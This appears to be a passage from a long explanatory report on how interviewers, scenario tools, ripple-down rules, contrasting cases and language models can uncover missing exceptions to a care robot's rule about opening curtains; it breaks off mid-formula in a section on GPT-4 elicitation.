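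Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, tried to rule out memory by using situations that nobody had seen before. They made videos of a game in which eight players start in a line and fetch water as quickly as they can. Some videos had a single well or a narrow access point, so the players would get in one another's way if they all rushed for the water. In others, everyone could reach a stream or a well at the same time, so standing in line only slowed the players at the back. In each video, one player, a few players or all eight left the line and headed straight for the water. After each of the 21 videos, people judged whether one particular player had acted acceptably.

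The analysis covered 58 people. They accepted a single player leaving the line in 89% of trials when the line was unnecessary and in 28% when it was needed to keep things fair. When all eight players left, the figures were 95% and 72%. No participant condemned leaving the line in every video. The delay the players caused did not account for the difference between the two kinds of map. The difference persisted in a second study, in which all the players but one had to commit to a choice before the game began, so people can't have been objecting only because others might follow one player's example.

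Kwon and colleagues conclude that people know what a rule is for as well as what it says, and use its purpose to judge unfamiliar cases. Their example is taking a napkin from a café without paying. Most people would let someone take one to stop a nosebleed, but wouldn't let them take the whole stack home. Someone who understands why the rule against stealing exists can judge both cases without having stored a verdict on either.

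A further experiment, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023), separated the purpose of the line from the actual results of leaving it. In the experiment, 49 people judged players who left the line in 39 maps. The researchers used a computer simulation to estimate what would have happened if all the players had felt free to leave, a test called universalisation. They also calculated how the one player's action had actually affected the total time everyone spent, the harm to each player and the gap between the first and last to finish. In one map, a player slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This saves time overall, reduces inequality and harms the others only slightly, but people still judged it wrong. If everyone had done the same, the path would have jammed. Across all the maps, both universalisation and actual outcomes helped explain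 people's judgements.

Working this out in full would be very hard, because each imaginary player has to anticipate what all the others will do. *How do People Universalize?* therefore compares shortcuts that people might be using. The difficulty also suggests why a concrete case could be necessary. A person who watches a video can see where the wells and the narrow path are. If an interviewer asked her in general terms when a player may leave the line, she would have to imagine a map before she could answer, and do so again for each exception.

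The game is strong evidence that people can judge a case without a stored verdict on it, but weaker evidence that they reasoned from the purpose of the rule. Someone who has watched a supermarket open a second till may have recognised the same pattern in a map with several wells, and so relied on memory. Another person may have thought that the rule against cutting in doesn't apply when nobody needs to queue, which would be a limit to the rule rather than an exception. Most importantly, Kwon and colleagues did not first ask people to list the exceptions to the rule. Perhaps some of them would have written that it is fine to leave a line that serves no purpose.

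### How far can the evidence separate these explanations?

More time alone does not seem to replace a prompt. Students in the 2008 study who considered their internship objectives for a week still missed more than half of them. In the 2010 internship experiment, students who learned that their lists were probably incomplete made them 43% to 76% longer in a single sitting. Nobody told them which objectives were missing, so what they added must have come from their own knowledge. This fits the retrieval explanation, but it doesn't prove that the objectives were already in memory, because a student who has to find nine more may well think up a few she had never considered.

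The same doubt applies to the objectives that students recognised on the master lists, since a student may start to want something only when she reads it there. Bond and colleagues could therefore measure how much the students' own lists left out, but not how much of that had ever been in memory.

So it's misleading to say in general that cases help people "recall" their exceptions. The word is accurate when the resident remembers her daughter on the sofa. It fits a narrow search less well, because she overlooked a topic, and once she considers the people in the room she may have to work out what she wants rather than remember it. It is wrong for the robot that is holding her up, because she had no earlier decision to recall. The word also affects how much an engineer trusts the answer. A resident who has remembered a settled habit will probably give the same answer next week, but the engineer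 has more reason to ask again if she has just made up her mind about something unfamiliar.

An experiment that nobody seems to have run could separate the explanations. It would use exceptions to a single rule, some from situations the participants had often been in and the rest from situations they could not have met. Participants would first list all the exceptions they could think of. Then some would get more time, some a warning that the list was incomplete, some a set of categories, and the rest a set of cases. If the problem is retrieval, participants who get the warning should recall many of the familiar exceptions they had missed. If the problem is narrow search, those who get the categories should find clearly more exceptions than those who get the warning. Exceptions that people work out on the spot should rarely appear without a case, however long the participants think.

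Until someone does, an interviewer has good reason to start with the quick prompts. She can ask for a list, explain that most lists are incomplete and ask for several more exceptions, then use her cases to find those still missing. With rules for machines, a large share may still be missing, because the resident has decades of experience with curtains but none with a robot that might be holding her up, carrying a hot drink or running out of battery when she asks it to open them.

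## How do engineers use scenarios to find missing requirements?

An interviewer needs cases to show the resident, but may be no better at imagining them than she is. To find missing requirements (statements of what a system must do), requirements engineers write down what normally happens when someone uses the system and then ask, at every step, what could be different. Software generates many of these questions for them.

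The most developed software of this kind came out of CREWS, a European research project of the 1990s. The first version of the software was CREWS-SAVRE. *Supporting Scenario-Based Requirements Engineering* (Sutcliffe, Maiden and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the method with a case study of a financial system. A team at City University, London, then developed ART-SCENE, the successor to CREWS-SAVRE. Maiden writes in *Systematic Scenario Walkthroughs with ART-SCENE* that its main use was to specify three air traffic management systems.

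### From a use case to "what if" questions

An engineer first writes a *use case*, a step-by-step description of how people and a system get something done together. The events that happen when everything goes to plan are its *normal course*. *Discovering Requirements with Scenarios* (Maiden, 2004) describes how ART-SCENE turns the use case into scenarios in two steps.

The first step is to list every order in which the events could happen, with each order as a scenario. Suppose the use case for the resident's morning has four events: the robot helps her wash, the robot helps her dress, she asks for the curtains to be open, and the robot opens them. If washing must come before dressing and the request before the opening, six orders are possible. In two of them, the robot opens the curtains after she has washed and before she has dressed. An engineer reading the six scenarios might notice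 that she would be exposed at the window, even without having thought about nakedness beforehand. But an engineer who wrote a use case about the curtains alone would miss the problem.

In the second step, the software attaches "what if" questions to each event. It takes them from a database of abnormal behaviours and states, many of which come from classifications of human error and machine failure. Seyff, Maiden and colleagues (2009) count more than 40 kinds in *Exploring How to Use Scenarios to Discover Requirements*, while Maiden's own count is more than 50. *The Mobile Scenario Presenter*, by Maiden, Seyff and Grünbacher, gives the example of a passenger who looks at a display of the buses due at a London stop. What if she doesn't look at it? What if she looks before she reaches the stop? What if she is unusually young or old?

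Nobody seems to have used ART-SCENE on the curtain rule, but its questions are general enough to try by hand:

| "What if" question | A situation it might bring to mind | What the resident might add |
|---|---|---|
| What if the request does not occur? | It is noon, and she is sitting in the dark because she forgot to ask | The robot offers to open the curtains |
| What if the request occurs earlier than expected? | The robot is still drying her after her wash | The robot keeps them closed and tells her why |
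| What if the person asking is unusually young? | Her four-year-old grandson keeps asking, for fun | The robot checks with her first |
| What if the resident lacks the necessary knowledge? | Builders have put up scaffolding outside since yesterday | The robot warns her before it opens them |
| What if the robot exhibits some abnormal behaviour? | Its arm jams with the curtains half open | The robot stops and calls for help |

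The software would supply only the first column. Somebody in the room still has to think of the towel or the grandson, so the software's questions are closer to category headings than to cases. That is a reason for caution, because headings did little to help the MBA students find what they had missed. Engineers can make the questions more specific by tailoring the database to a subject. For an airport, a question might be what happens if an aircraft takes the wrong taxiway to the terminal.

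The last column also shows that a missing requirement need not be an exception. Keeping the curtains closed while the resident is undressed is an exception to her rule, but offering to open them at noon is a new duty. Some exceptions don't involve anything abnormal. When her daughter is asleep on the sofa, the request is clear, the robot works and the resident knows what she is asking for, so she may never think of this case when asked about errors and failures.

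Once the engineer has accepted an exception, she can add the robot's refusal to the use case as an event and generate questions about that too. The question "What if the resident exhibits some abnormal behaviour?" might then bring up the resident's distress at being refused.

### The workshop

Engineers usually put the questions to a group of *stakeholders*, people who will use the system or have some other interest in it. In a workshop of about half a day, a trained facilitator shows them one scenario on a large screen, with the normal course of events on the left and the "what if" questions for the current event on the right. The group decides whether each unusual event could happen and whether the system must handle it. If the system must handle an event that no existing requirement covers, the group has found a missing requirement. The facilitator then asks how the system could avoid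 the event, respond to it or reduce its effects.

A scribe enters each new requirement into ART-SCENE, along with its type, the reason for it and the person it came from, and links it to the event that prompted it. In an interview about the curtains, an engineer could use a record like this to trace every exception back to the case and reason behind it.

### Guide words and misuse cases

Engineers can also produce "what if" questions without a database. In a hazard and operability study, which engineers at the British chemical company ICI devised in the 1960s, a team combines each action a system is meant to take with a short list of *guide words*. The usual ones are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, and some versions add words for timing, such as early and late. "More" applied to opening the curtains could mean that the robot opens them fully when the resident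 wanted only a little light. "As well as" could mean that it also knocks the plants off the windowsill. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences and checks whether anything already guards against it. Maiden suggests that ART-SCENE's questions can complement this kind of analysis.

A *misuse case* is a use case written for someone who wants to cause harm. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed the technique in 2000 as a way to find security requirements. The engineer might describe a burglar who shouts "open the curtains" through the letterbox to find out whether anyone is at home. The resident may decide that the robot should obey only voices it knows. The engineer then considers how the burglar could get round that, perhaps with a recording of the resident's voice, and looks for another requirement to stop him. A team using guide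 words could also think of a request from the wrong person, but it would have less reason to ask what he would try next.

### What the walkthroughs found

Systems engineers and air traffic controllers in France and the UK used ART-SCENE to specify a departure management system for airports such as Heathrow and Charles de Gaulle. They went through 12 scenarios in half-day workshops. Maiden and colleagues report that the workshops produced more than 300 new requirements, about 25 per scenario. The participants also changed the scenarios to give controllers less automated support than the engineers had planned. The total doesn't show how many of the requirements came from "what if" questions.

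Seyff and colleagues did separate them in two later projects, one on a system to reduce noise and emissions from aircraft at Belfast City Airport and the other on software to help people learn at work. In both, they compared workshops with workplace walkthroughs. During a walkthrough, a facilitator watched people work and questioned them while a scribe followed the scenario on a handheld computer. In the workshops for the learning software, participants could also try out a prototype and see ideas from an earlier creativity workshop.

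| | Airport: workshops | Airport: workplace | Learning software: workshops | Learning software: workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthroughs | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Requirements | 88 | 59 | 228 | 160 |
| Average per walkthrough | 22 | 59 | 28.5 | 26.7 |
| Fewest and most in one walkthrough | 12 and 32 | 59 | 10 and 46 | 7 and 52 |
| From the normal course | 84 | 59 | 176 | 133 |
| From "what if" questions | 4 | 0 | 52 | 27 |

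The "what if" questions were meant to reveal omissions, but they produced only 3% of the requirements for the airport and 20% of those for the learning software. The main reason seems to be a lack of time. The workshops went through the whole normal course first, and most of the airport workshops ended before the group reached most of the questions. For the learning software, the longest scenario and its four variations had 457 questions in total, so a four-hour workshop spent only on them would have allowed about half a minute for each. Seyff and colleagues suggest writing scenarios with fewer normal events to leave more time for the unusual ones.

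The questions may have worked better for the learning software because the researchers had added some based on published work about learning. For the airport they used only general questions, such as what happens if a dispatcher, who coordinates an aircraft's preparation for departure, lacks the necessary knowledge. But the scenarios for the learning software also had fewer normal events, and its workshops had the prototype, so we can't tell from the figures which difference mattered.

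The split also understates how many exceptions people found, because it classifies each requirement by the event it was attached to, and a discussion of a normal event can turn to unusual circumstances. All 59 requirements from the airport workplace count as coming from the normal course, yet 14 of them concern bad weather. One of these requires the system to recognise 50 knots as the maximum wind speed for parking an Airbus A320 or A321 on a stand. An interviewer would hope to find limits like this on normal procedures.

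Those 14 requirements came up because the weather was bad that day, which led the facilitator to ask how it affected the work. A dispatcher then produced a document listing the restrictions. On the same visit, the facilitator came across the office of the dispatch coordinator, whose role the project had overlooked, and recorded 12 requirements for that job. Dispatchers had attended all four workshops, but the workshops produced only six requirements about dispatchers, compared with 20 from the workplace. The visit also added to the scenario nine "what if" events that the software had not generated, such as the stand being occupied.

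An interviewer could apply this to the curtain rule by visiting the resident at home in the morning. The interviewer might see the tower block opposite, or the daughter on the sofa, without having to ask a question that brings up either. But one visit shows only what happens that day, so if the sun is shining, nobody is likely to mention the wind.

The workplace visits also took less of the stakeholders' time. At the airport they produced 8.2 requirements per hour of stakeholder time, compared with 1.1 in the workshops. For the learning software, the figures were 13.2 and 17.7 at the two workplaces and almost 3.0 in the workshops. The difference was smaller per hour of analysts' time, with 8.3 and 6.2 requirements at the workplaces and 5.8 in the workshops. The workplace facilitators also inferred many requirements, which stakeholders later confirmed. Seyff and colleagues have since allowed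 analysts to propose requirements in workshops too, which may be efficient but increases the risk of leading the stakeholders.

The evidence that the prototype helped is weak. Seyff and colleagues compare an average of 28.5 requirements in the workshops with a prototype to 26.7 in the airport workshops without one. But 26.7 is their average for the learning software's workplace visits, and the average for the airport workshops is 22 by their own counts. The corrected difference is larger, but the workshops still involved different systems and different groups of people.

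Repeating a scenario can uncover requirements that the first walkthrough missed. When workplace visits for the learning software reused scenarios from earlier workshops, more than four in five of the resulting requirements were new, although the visits involved different people in different places.

### Would people have thought of these requirements anyway?

ART-SCENE relies on the assumption that people find more requirements by recognising events in a scenario than by trying to recall them. Seyff and colleagues take this assumption from memory research and build it into their model of how the method works. Their two projects did not test it, because nobody listed requirements without a scenario for comparison.

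The order of events gives some indirect evidence that the scenarios helped. Before the airport walkthroughs, the team had held brainstorming sessions and a creativity workshop and had derived requirements from models of the airport's operations. The walkthroughs then produced requirements that all this work had missed. But several more hours with pilots, controllers and a facilitator might have produced new requirements even without the scenarios. In the internship experiment, just warning students that their lists were incomplete had a large effect.

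The tool's developers also ran and evaluated the walkthroughs. They acknowledge that they studied working projects, with few walkthroughs and no experimental controls. They also note that the workplace visits always came after the workshops, so the facilitators may have known more by then, and that the facilitator and scribe may have wanted the visits to succeed. Stakeholders checked the recorded requirements, but the researchers didn't add any unneeded requirements to test how readily stakeholders would approve them.

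In one controlled experiment on a related technique, 85 master's students looked for requirements for systems that must adapt when their surroundings change. Using 15 trigger questions produced significantly more fragments of requirements than brainstorming alone. The robot that must sometimes keep the curtains closed is a system of this kind, so the result is encouraging for "what if" questions. We can't tell from it whether attaching the questions to a scenario helps further, or whether people who have to live with a system would accept what the students wrote.

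Another experiment added rich media, which were expensive to make, to ART-SCENE's text scenarios. Alspaugh, Tomlinson and Baumer report in *Using Social Agents to Visualize Software Scenarios* that people discovered more alternative courses with the media, but did not end up with more requirements. This may be because several unusual events can lead to the same requirement. A window cleaner, a passer-by and a neighbour are three reasons to keep the curtains closed while the resident is undressed, but they add only one exception to her rule.

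There is reasonable evidence that asking stakeholders questions brings out requirements they would otherwise miss, but much less evidence that scenarios are the best way to ask. A fair test would give two groups of stakeholders equal time and the same warning that their lists of requirements are incomplete, but show the scenarios to only one group.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write scenarios without a database of abnormal events, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it may leave out the unusual ones. *Think Like an Engineer* (2025) examines scenarios that models wrote in Gherkin, a format that gives a starting condition (*given*), an event (*when*) and the system's response (*then*). For the curtains, a scenario could be "given that the resident is dressed, when she asks, then the robot opens the curtains". The paper reports a 72.7% rate of missing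 edge cases, and most of the scenarios had no error handling or alternative course. It proposes a system called RequireCEG, which uses cause-and-effect graphs to check the scenarios and fill in what is missing.

Models leave similar gaps when they write software tests. In *From What to How* (2026), a DeepSeek model tested what happened when something was confirmed or cancelled but consistently overlooked the case where it was still pending. In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and a LLaMA model omitted a test that people had included, in which a user uploads a PDF instead of a cover image. In both evaluations, models also wrote nearly identical tests. In an interview, such duplicates would use up the resident's patience without finding anything. Stronger models have since appeared, so we can't tell from these results how often a current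 one would make the same mistakes.

Asking a model to check a list people wrote may not solve the problem either. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), an off-the-shelf model was highly unreliable at detecting incomplete requirements and never detected an unnecessary one. If a model finds no gaps in the resident's rule, that isn't a good reason for an engineer to stop looking.

Researchers can measure omissions by comparing a model's output with a reference list. *LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) does this for four models that wrote use cases, business rules and workflows for a system to manage a mess, or communal dining hall. The scoring penalises redundant and incorrect details as well as omissions, so a model can't do well just by writing more. But as with the master lists of objectives, a requirement that isn't on the reference list doesn't count as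 missing.

Some researchers also use models to simulate the stakeholders. *iReDev* (2025) describes Elicitron, in which simulated users go through scenarios with a product and then answer an interviewer's questions. The aim is to uncover needs that people might not state. Simulated residents could suggest cases for the curtain rule, but only the real resident can accept an exception.

A model might be more useful for filling in the details that ART-SCENE leaves to participants. The engineer would keep the fixed set of questions, so that the model didn't determine which topics were covered, and have the model turn each question into a situation in the resident's own flat. For example, "What if the request occurs earlier than expected?" could become a situation in which the robot dries her beside an uncovered window. To find out whether this helps, researchers would have to show residents both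 versions and count the exceptions they accept. Comparing a model's output with a reference document can't measure this.

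## How do corrections and comparisons expose a missing condition?

To answer the "what if" questions in a scenario, the resident has to imagine what could go wrong. She may find it easier to object to something in front of her. If the robot announces, while she is drying herself, that it is about to open the curtains, she knows at once that it shouldn't. She then has to say how this occasion differs from those when opening them was right, and her answer supplies a condition her rule left out.

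Builders of expert systems turned this kind of correction into an algorithm. Designers of shopping software worked out which examples are likely to prompt a correction. Research on learning helps explain why people notice things when they see two cases that they miss when they see only one.

### Why an expert's explanation depends on the comparison

The algorithm grew out of maintaining Garvan ES1, a medical expert system that added clinical comments to patients' laboratory results from 1984. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) summarises the general lesson that Paul Compton and R. Jansen drew from this work in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990): experts justify a conclusion in a particular context, by giving reasons for thinking it correct, and never explain how they reached it. Kang, Preston and Compton add, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation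 of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, that the justification varies with the context in which somebody asks for it.

The resident might do the same. Suppose she says the robot should keep the curtains closed at eight in the morning, when she has just washed. If the interviewer asks how this differs from yesterday, when she was dressed, she will say she has nothing on. If he asks how it differs from last night, when she was undressed in the dark, she will say it is light and people can see in. Both reasons are true, but an engineer who turned either into a general rule would make the robot refuse too often. Compton and Jansen concluded that engineers should collect knowledge one case at a time and keep each rule together with the case that prompted it.

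The word "never" goes further than their evidence, which came from watching experts correct a working system. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* discusses ripple-down rules, the method that came out of this argument, among several tools based on the idea that people construct knowledge as they act. It calls for an experiment to test how well the tools address that idea. Ripple-down rules require only the weaker claim that people can say what separates two cases more easily than they can state a complete rule.

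### Ripple-down rules

A system of *ripple-down rules* stores each rule with its *cornerstone case*, the case that led someone to add it. In the original version, a correction has five steps:

1. The system answers a new case.
2. The expert rejects the answer and gives the right one.
3. The system shows her the cornerstone case of the rule that produced the wrong answer.
4. She names a feature that the new case has and the cornerstone case lacks.
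5. The system attaches a new rule to the old one as an exception, with that feature as its condition, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

The old rule stays as it was. Three cases would be enough to teach the robot a version of the curtain rule:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | She is dressed and asks for the curtains to be open | The next morning, she asks while she is undressed | That night, she asks while undressed, with the lamps off |
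| Robot's answer | Leave them alone (its default) | Open them | Keep them closed |
| Her answer | Open them | Keep them closed | Open them |
| Cornerstone case shown | None | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| Feature she names | She asked | She is undressed | The room is dark |
| Rule added | Open them if she asks | Exception: keep them closed if she is undressed | Exception to that: open them if the room is dark |

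To answer the next request, the robot starts from its default. Whenever a rule's condition holds, the robot checks the exceptions to that rule, and it follows the last rule whose condition held. If she asks again while undressed in daylight, the first two conditions hold and the third doesn't, so the robot keeps the curtains closed.

Step 4 ensures that the robot still gives its old answer in the stored cornerstone case, because the new condition is false there. It doesn't protect other cases. In the second case, the resident could have named the towel over the robot's arm, which also separates the two mornings. The robot would then refuse whenever it carried a towel, even on occasions it used to handle correctly. Kang and colleagues saw this kind of error in rule systems they built by simulation. The systems got some cases wrong that they had previously got right, though far fewer than the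 new cases they got wrong.

A later version lets several rules apply to a case at once. Each new rule may then clash with several cornerstone cases, and there may be no single feature that separates the new case from all of them. Suppose the robot has stored two cases in which it should open the curtains, one where the resident is dressed in daylight and one where she is undressed in the dark. In the new case she is undressed in daylight and wants them closed. Neither feature alone separates this case from both stored cases, so the system shows her one stored case at a time. She names "undressed" as the difference from the first, then adds "in daylight" when she sees the second.

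This could become tedious if she had to look at dozens of old cases. To find out how many she would need, Kang and colleagues used simulated experts, sets of rules that a machine-learning program had derived from data on chess, noughts and crosses, and the cases from Garvan ES1. On average, the simulated experts needed to compare a new case with only about two to seven stored ones before a rule was precise enough, although the researchers had placed each new rule where the most stored cases would reach it. Even a simulated expert that picked features at random never needed more than 19 comparisons.

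### What happened in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a trainee pathologist built its roughly 2,000 rules, adding all but about 200 of them after the system went into use. Compton's *Ripple Down Rules* summarises a 2006 paper on a laboratory that used a commercial successor. Over 29 months, its pathologists added more than 16,000 rules as a minor addition to their normal duties. The system interpreted about six million patient reports in that time, so they added about one rule for every 375 reports.

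A pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add a rule, because she has already noticed what is wrong with the comment and only has to select the feature. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* also describes a set of 3,000 rules that grew over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The pathologists were still finding exceptions after years of use. The qualification problem would lead us to expect this, although medical practice may also have changed in that time.

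These figures are good evidence that busy people can keep adding exceptions with little effort. They are much weaker evidence about coverage, because nobody counted the mistakes the pathologists missed. Compton also owns a small share of the company that sells the software, and the figures on how widely laboratories use it come from the company's documents.

The resident would get far less practice than a pathologist. PEIRS commented on about 100 reports a day, whereas the resident might ask for the curtains once or twice. She would need about two months to produce as many cases as the hospital did in a day, and most would be ordinary mornings.

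An IBM project suggests why it is worth asking a person for the feature, rather than having software infer it from her verdicts. Researchers compared ripple-down rules with statistical methods for correcting Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the area used to develop them, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole of India. This is probably because the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like, while the statistical methods had picked up local patterns. The resident likewise knows that the towel is irrelevant, even if the robot was carrying one every time she told it to keep the curtains closed.

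### Order, repetition and late corrections

The order of the cases affects how many corrections an expert has to make. In Richards's example, an expert sees a leopard and adds the rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard. Then she sees a toad with black spots and has to add an exception. If she had seen the toad first, she would have known that spots were not enough and might have written a better rule for the leopard.

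Kang and colleagues ran their simulations with the cases in nine random orders. The results varied less for the later version of the method than for the original, probably because the later version checks each new rule against several cornerstone cases. But they ran no statistical tests. Their simulated expert also gives the same verdict on a case wherever it falls in the order, while a person's verdict can change depending on the cases they saw earlier.

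The original version can also make an expert teach the same exception twice. Suppose the resident, while dressed, has taught the robot to keep the curtains closed if her daughter is asleep on the sofa. The robot checks this exception only when the resident is dressed. One winter morning, she asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed in the dark. It follows the exception for darkness and opens them, and the rattle wakes her daughter, so she has to teach the exception again. The later version would check both exceptions, but it might conclude that it should both open the curtains and keep them closed, and the resident would have to cancel one of these answers. Commercial versions reduce the repetition by copying a correction to other rules that produced the same mistake.

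The most serious problem for a care robot is that the method finds an exception only after the system has given a wrong answer. A pathologist checked PEIRS's comments and could catch a bad one. But if the robot acts on its answer, the resident may already be standing naked at an open window when she corrects it.

An interviewer can avoid this by describing imaginary cases and asking her to correct what the robot proposes to do. Richards notes that the cases can be hypothetical, though the method was designed for cases that arise in the course of work. The laboratory's patients supplied a stream of new cases, but an interviewer has to invent them.

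Another safeguard is to have the system recognise when a case is unfamiliar. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues studied a system that alerts the expert if any feature of a case has a value outside the range seen in earlier cases that followed the same rules. A robot that had only opened the curtains for a dressed resident would check with her the first time she asked while undressed. But the warning can't help with features the robot doesn't record, such as whether anyone is asleep on the sofa. It would also miss an unusual combination of familiar values, because it checks each feature separately.

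### Choosing examples that people will object to

People can correct only what they see, so the choice of examples matters. Likewise, a shopper who asks software for a cheap notebook computer with a long battery life may see only models that weigh about three kilograms. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) point out that she may then never say she wants a lighter one, because nothing on the screen makes her think about weight.

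They worked with *example critiquing*, in which the software shows a few products, the shopper says what is wrong with them, and the software adds her criticisms to its record of what she wants before searching again. The researchers' addition was to show some products that are not the best match for her stated preferences but probably would be if she had one more. Their example is a student looking for somewhere to live:

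| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student has asked only for a low rent, so the software shows her option 1. She would also like somewhere unfurnished and less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so. Showing her option 6, which has the shortest journey, could put her off because it is furnished and costs 300 francs more. Option 5 differs from option 1 in every respect, but she could get each of those differences more cheaply from option 2 or 3. Option 4 is a better suggestion because, although it costs more than options 1 and 2, it has an advantage over both if she wants a studio, an unfurnished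 place or a short journey. She would also choose it if she had thought of everything she wanted.

The simplest way to automate this choice is to count how many options do at least as well as a given one on the preferences stated so far, and suggest the option with the lowest count. Here it would pick option 2, which only option 1 beats on rent. But option 2 is just a more expensive room with a longer journey, so it is unlikely to remind the student of anything she wants. Viappiani and colleagues also developed a more precise method that considers the options' features.

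In one study, 40 people each used the software with and without suggestions. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the person still preferred it after looking through all the options. The suggestions led people to state more preferences and improved accuracy by up to 78%, for about the same effort. *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani, 2006) reports another comparison, in which example critiquing was almost three times as accurate as filling in a preference form and took only slightly more effort.

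The suggestions may have created some of the preferences rather than uncovering them. But when the shoppers then saw everything on offer, more of them kept their choice, so the added preferences seem to have helped them. The resident can't check her rule this way, because nobody can show her every situation in which she might ask for the curtains.

An interviewer can still borrow the principle. Suppose the resident has said that the robot should open the curtains unless she is undressed. A useful next case is one where this rule gives a clear answer but a single further concern could overturn it, such as an ordinary morning with her daughter asleep on the sofa. Adding a burglar and a power cut would make her verdict harder to interpret. Unlike the shopping software, the interviewer has no fixed list of features to vary, and the missing exception may depend on something nobody has thought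 to include.

Viappiani and colleagues also warn that people may answer a direct question with a substitute for what they want. If the software asks the student whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "apartment" because she wants an unfurnished place and apartments are usually unfurnished. She would then miss the unfurnished studio. If an interviewer asks the resident when the robot should refuse to open the curtains, she may say "before nine" because she washes then. The robot would then refuse at half past eight even if she is already dressed, and open them at noon even if she is changing.

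### Changing one detail at a time

A *contrast pair* is two cases that differ in one feature, so if the verdict changes, that feature must have made the difference. A pair that differs only in the time of day can show whether the time matters in itself.

Suppose the interviewer describes the resident at eight in the morning, undressed, in daylight, at a window that faces the street, and she says that the robot should keep the curtains closed. Any of these four features could be the reason, or any combination of them, which makes 15 possible conditions. The interviewer then changes one feature at a time and leaves the rest of the original case as it was:

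| Change to the original case | Her verdict | Conditions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keep them closed | 15 |
| She is dressed | Open them | 8 |
| It is dark and the lamps are off | Open them | 4 |
| The window faces a blank wall | Open them | 2 |
| It is four in the afternoon | Keep them closed | 1 |

The exception applies when she is undressed, in the light, where people can see in, whatever the time of day. If the interviewer had changed two features at once, so that she was dressed and it was dark, the verdict "open" would have left 12 of the 15 conditions possible, because either change could explain it.

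Contrast pairs can also test whether an expert has named the right feature in a ripple-down system. A cornerstone case usually differs from the new one in many ways, and the system accepts any difference the expert picks. If the resident blames the towel, the interviewer can describe the same morning without the towel. She will still want the curtains closed, which shows that she named the wrong feature.

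The reasoning behind the table assumes that only one set of features justifies the verdict. If the robot is also holding the resident up while she is undressed, it has two good reasons to leave the curtains alone. When the interviewer changes the case so that she is dressed, she still says "keep them closed" because the robot is still holding her up, and he wrongly concludes that clothes don't matter. He should therefore start from a case with only one apparent reason to refuse. Some features are also hard to change without changing others. If the new case has her dressed at eight, she may assume the robot has finished helping her and has its hands free.

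We can work out by logic what an interviewer can learn from a contrast pair, but we need evidence to know whether people notice more when they compare cases, and that evidence comes mostly from teaching. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) proposed that analysing contrasting cases helps learners notice distinctions that prepare them to understand an explanation. In its three classroom studies, college students analysed simplified designs and data from classic psychology experiments, then read a text or heard a lecture about the phenomena. Students who had looked for patterns in the data and graphed them learned more from the lecture than students who had summarised a chapter on the same experiments.

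This is indirect evidence for interviews, because the researchers measured what students learned from a later explanation, and the students who analysed the data had to invent a way to present the data as well as compare cases. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner isolated the effect of comparison better by giving teams of negotiators the same two training cases and asking some teams to compare them and others to analyse them separately. The teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the strategy from those cases in a new negotiation. The teams that analysed them separately did no better than teams with no training. However, the two cases shared a principle, so the teams were looking for a similarity, whereas the resident has to find a difference.

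Teaching experiments give mixed guidance on whether the interviewer should point out the difference. In Schwartz's experiment with 128 adolescents, some students learned the relevant physics concepts before working on contrasting cases, while others first had to invent formulas from the same cases. Both groups became equally proficient with the formulas, but Schwartz concluded that telling students first can stop them from learning the underlying structure. *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, an experiment with 80 eighth-grade students, supports offering some help. When students had nothing to invent, those who checked ready-made comparisons learned more from a later explanation than those who had to make their own.

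None of these experiments asked people about rules of their own, so they can only suggest how to run an interview. The interviewer could sensibly put the two mornings side by side and let the resident say what differs, then point out the difference if she doesn't see it. He should also record which of them named it, because pointing out a feature may make it seem more important to her.

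## Can a language model supply the cases?

An interviewer who changes one detail at a time has to invent a new case after almost every answer, while the resident waits. A language model can write one in seconds, taking into account everything the resident has said. In an early experiment, a model that had questioned people for five minutes often predicted their later verdicts better than one that had read descriptions the people had written themselves. It is less clear that cases work better than plain questions. Models also tend to repeat themselves unless something forces them to vary.

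### An early experiment with GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called their approach *generative active task elicitation*. In ordinary active learning, a program picks the most informative examples from a fixed pool and asks a person to label them. Here the model writes the examples itself. For cases, the procedure is:

1. The researchers tell the model what to find out, such as when a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and give it one sample case.
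2. The model reads the conversation so far and writes the edge case that it expects to reveal the most, on an aspect that earlier cases have not covered.
3. The person gives a verdict, adding as much explanation as she likes.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.
5. The model rereads the conversation and predicts the person's verdicts on new cases.

Li and colleagues express the goal as a sum that should be as small as possible, on average, across people:

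α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

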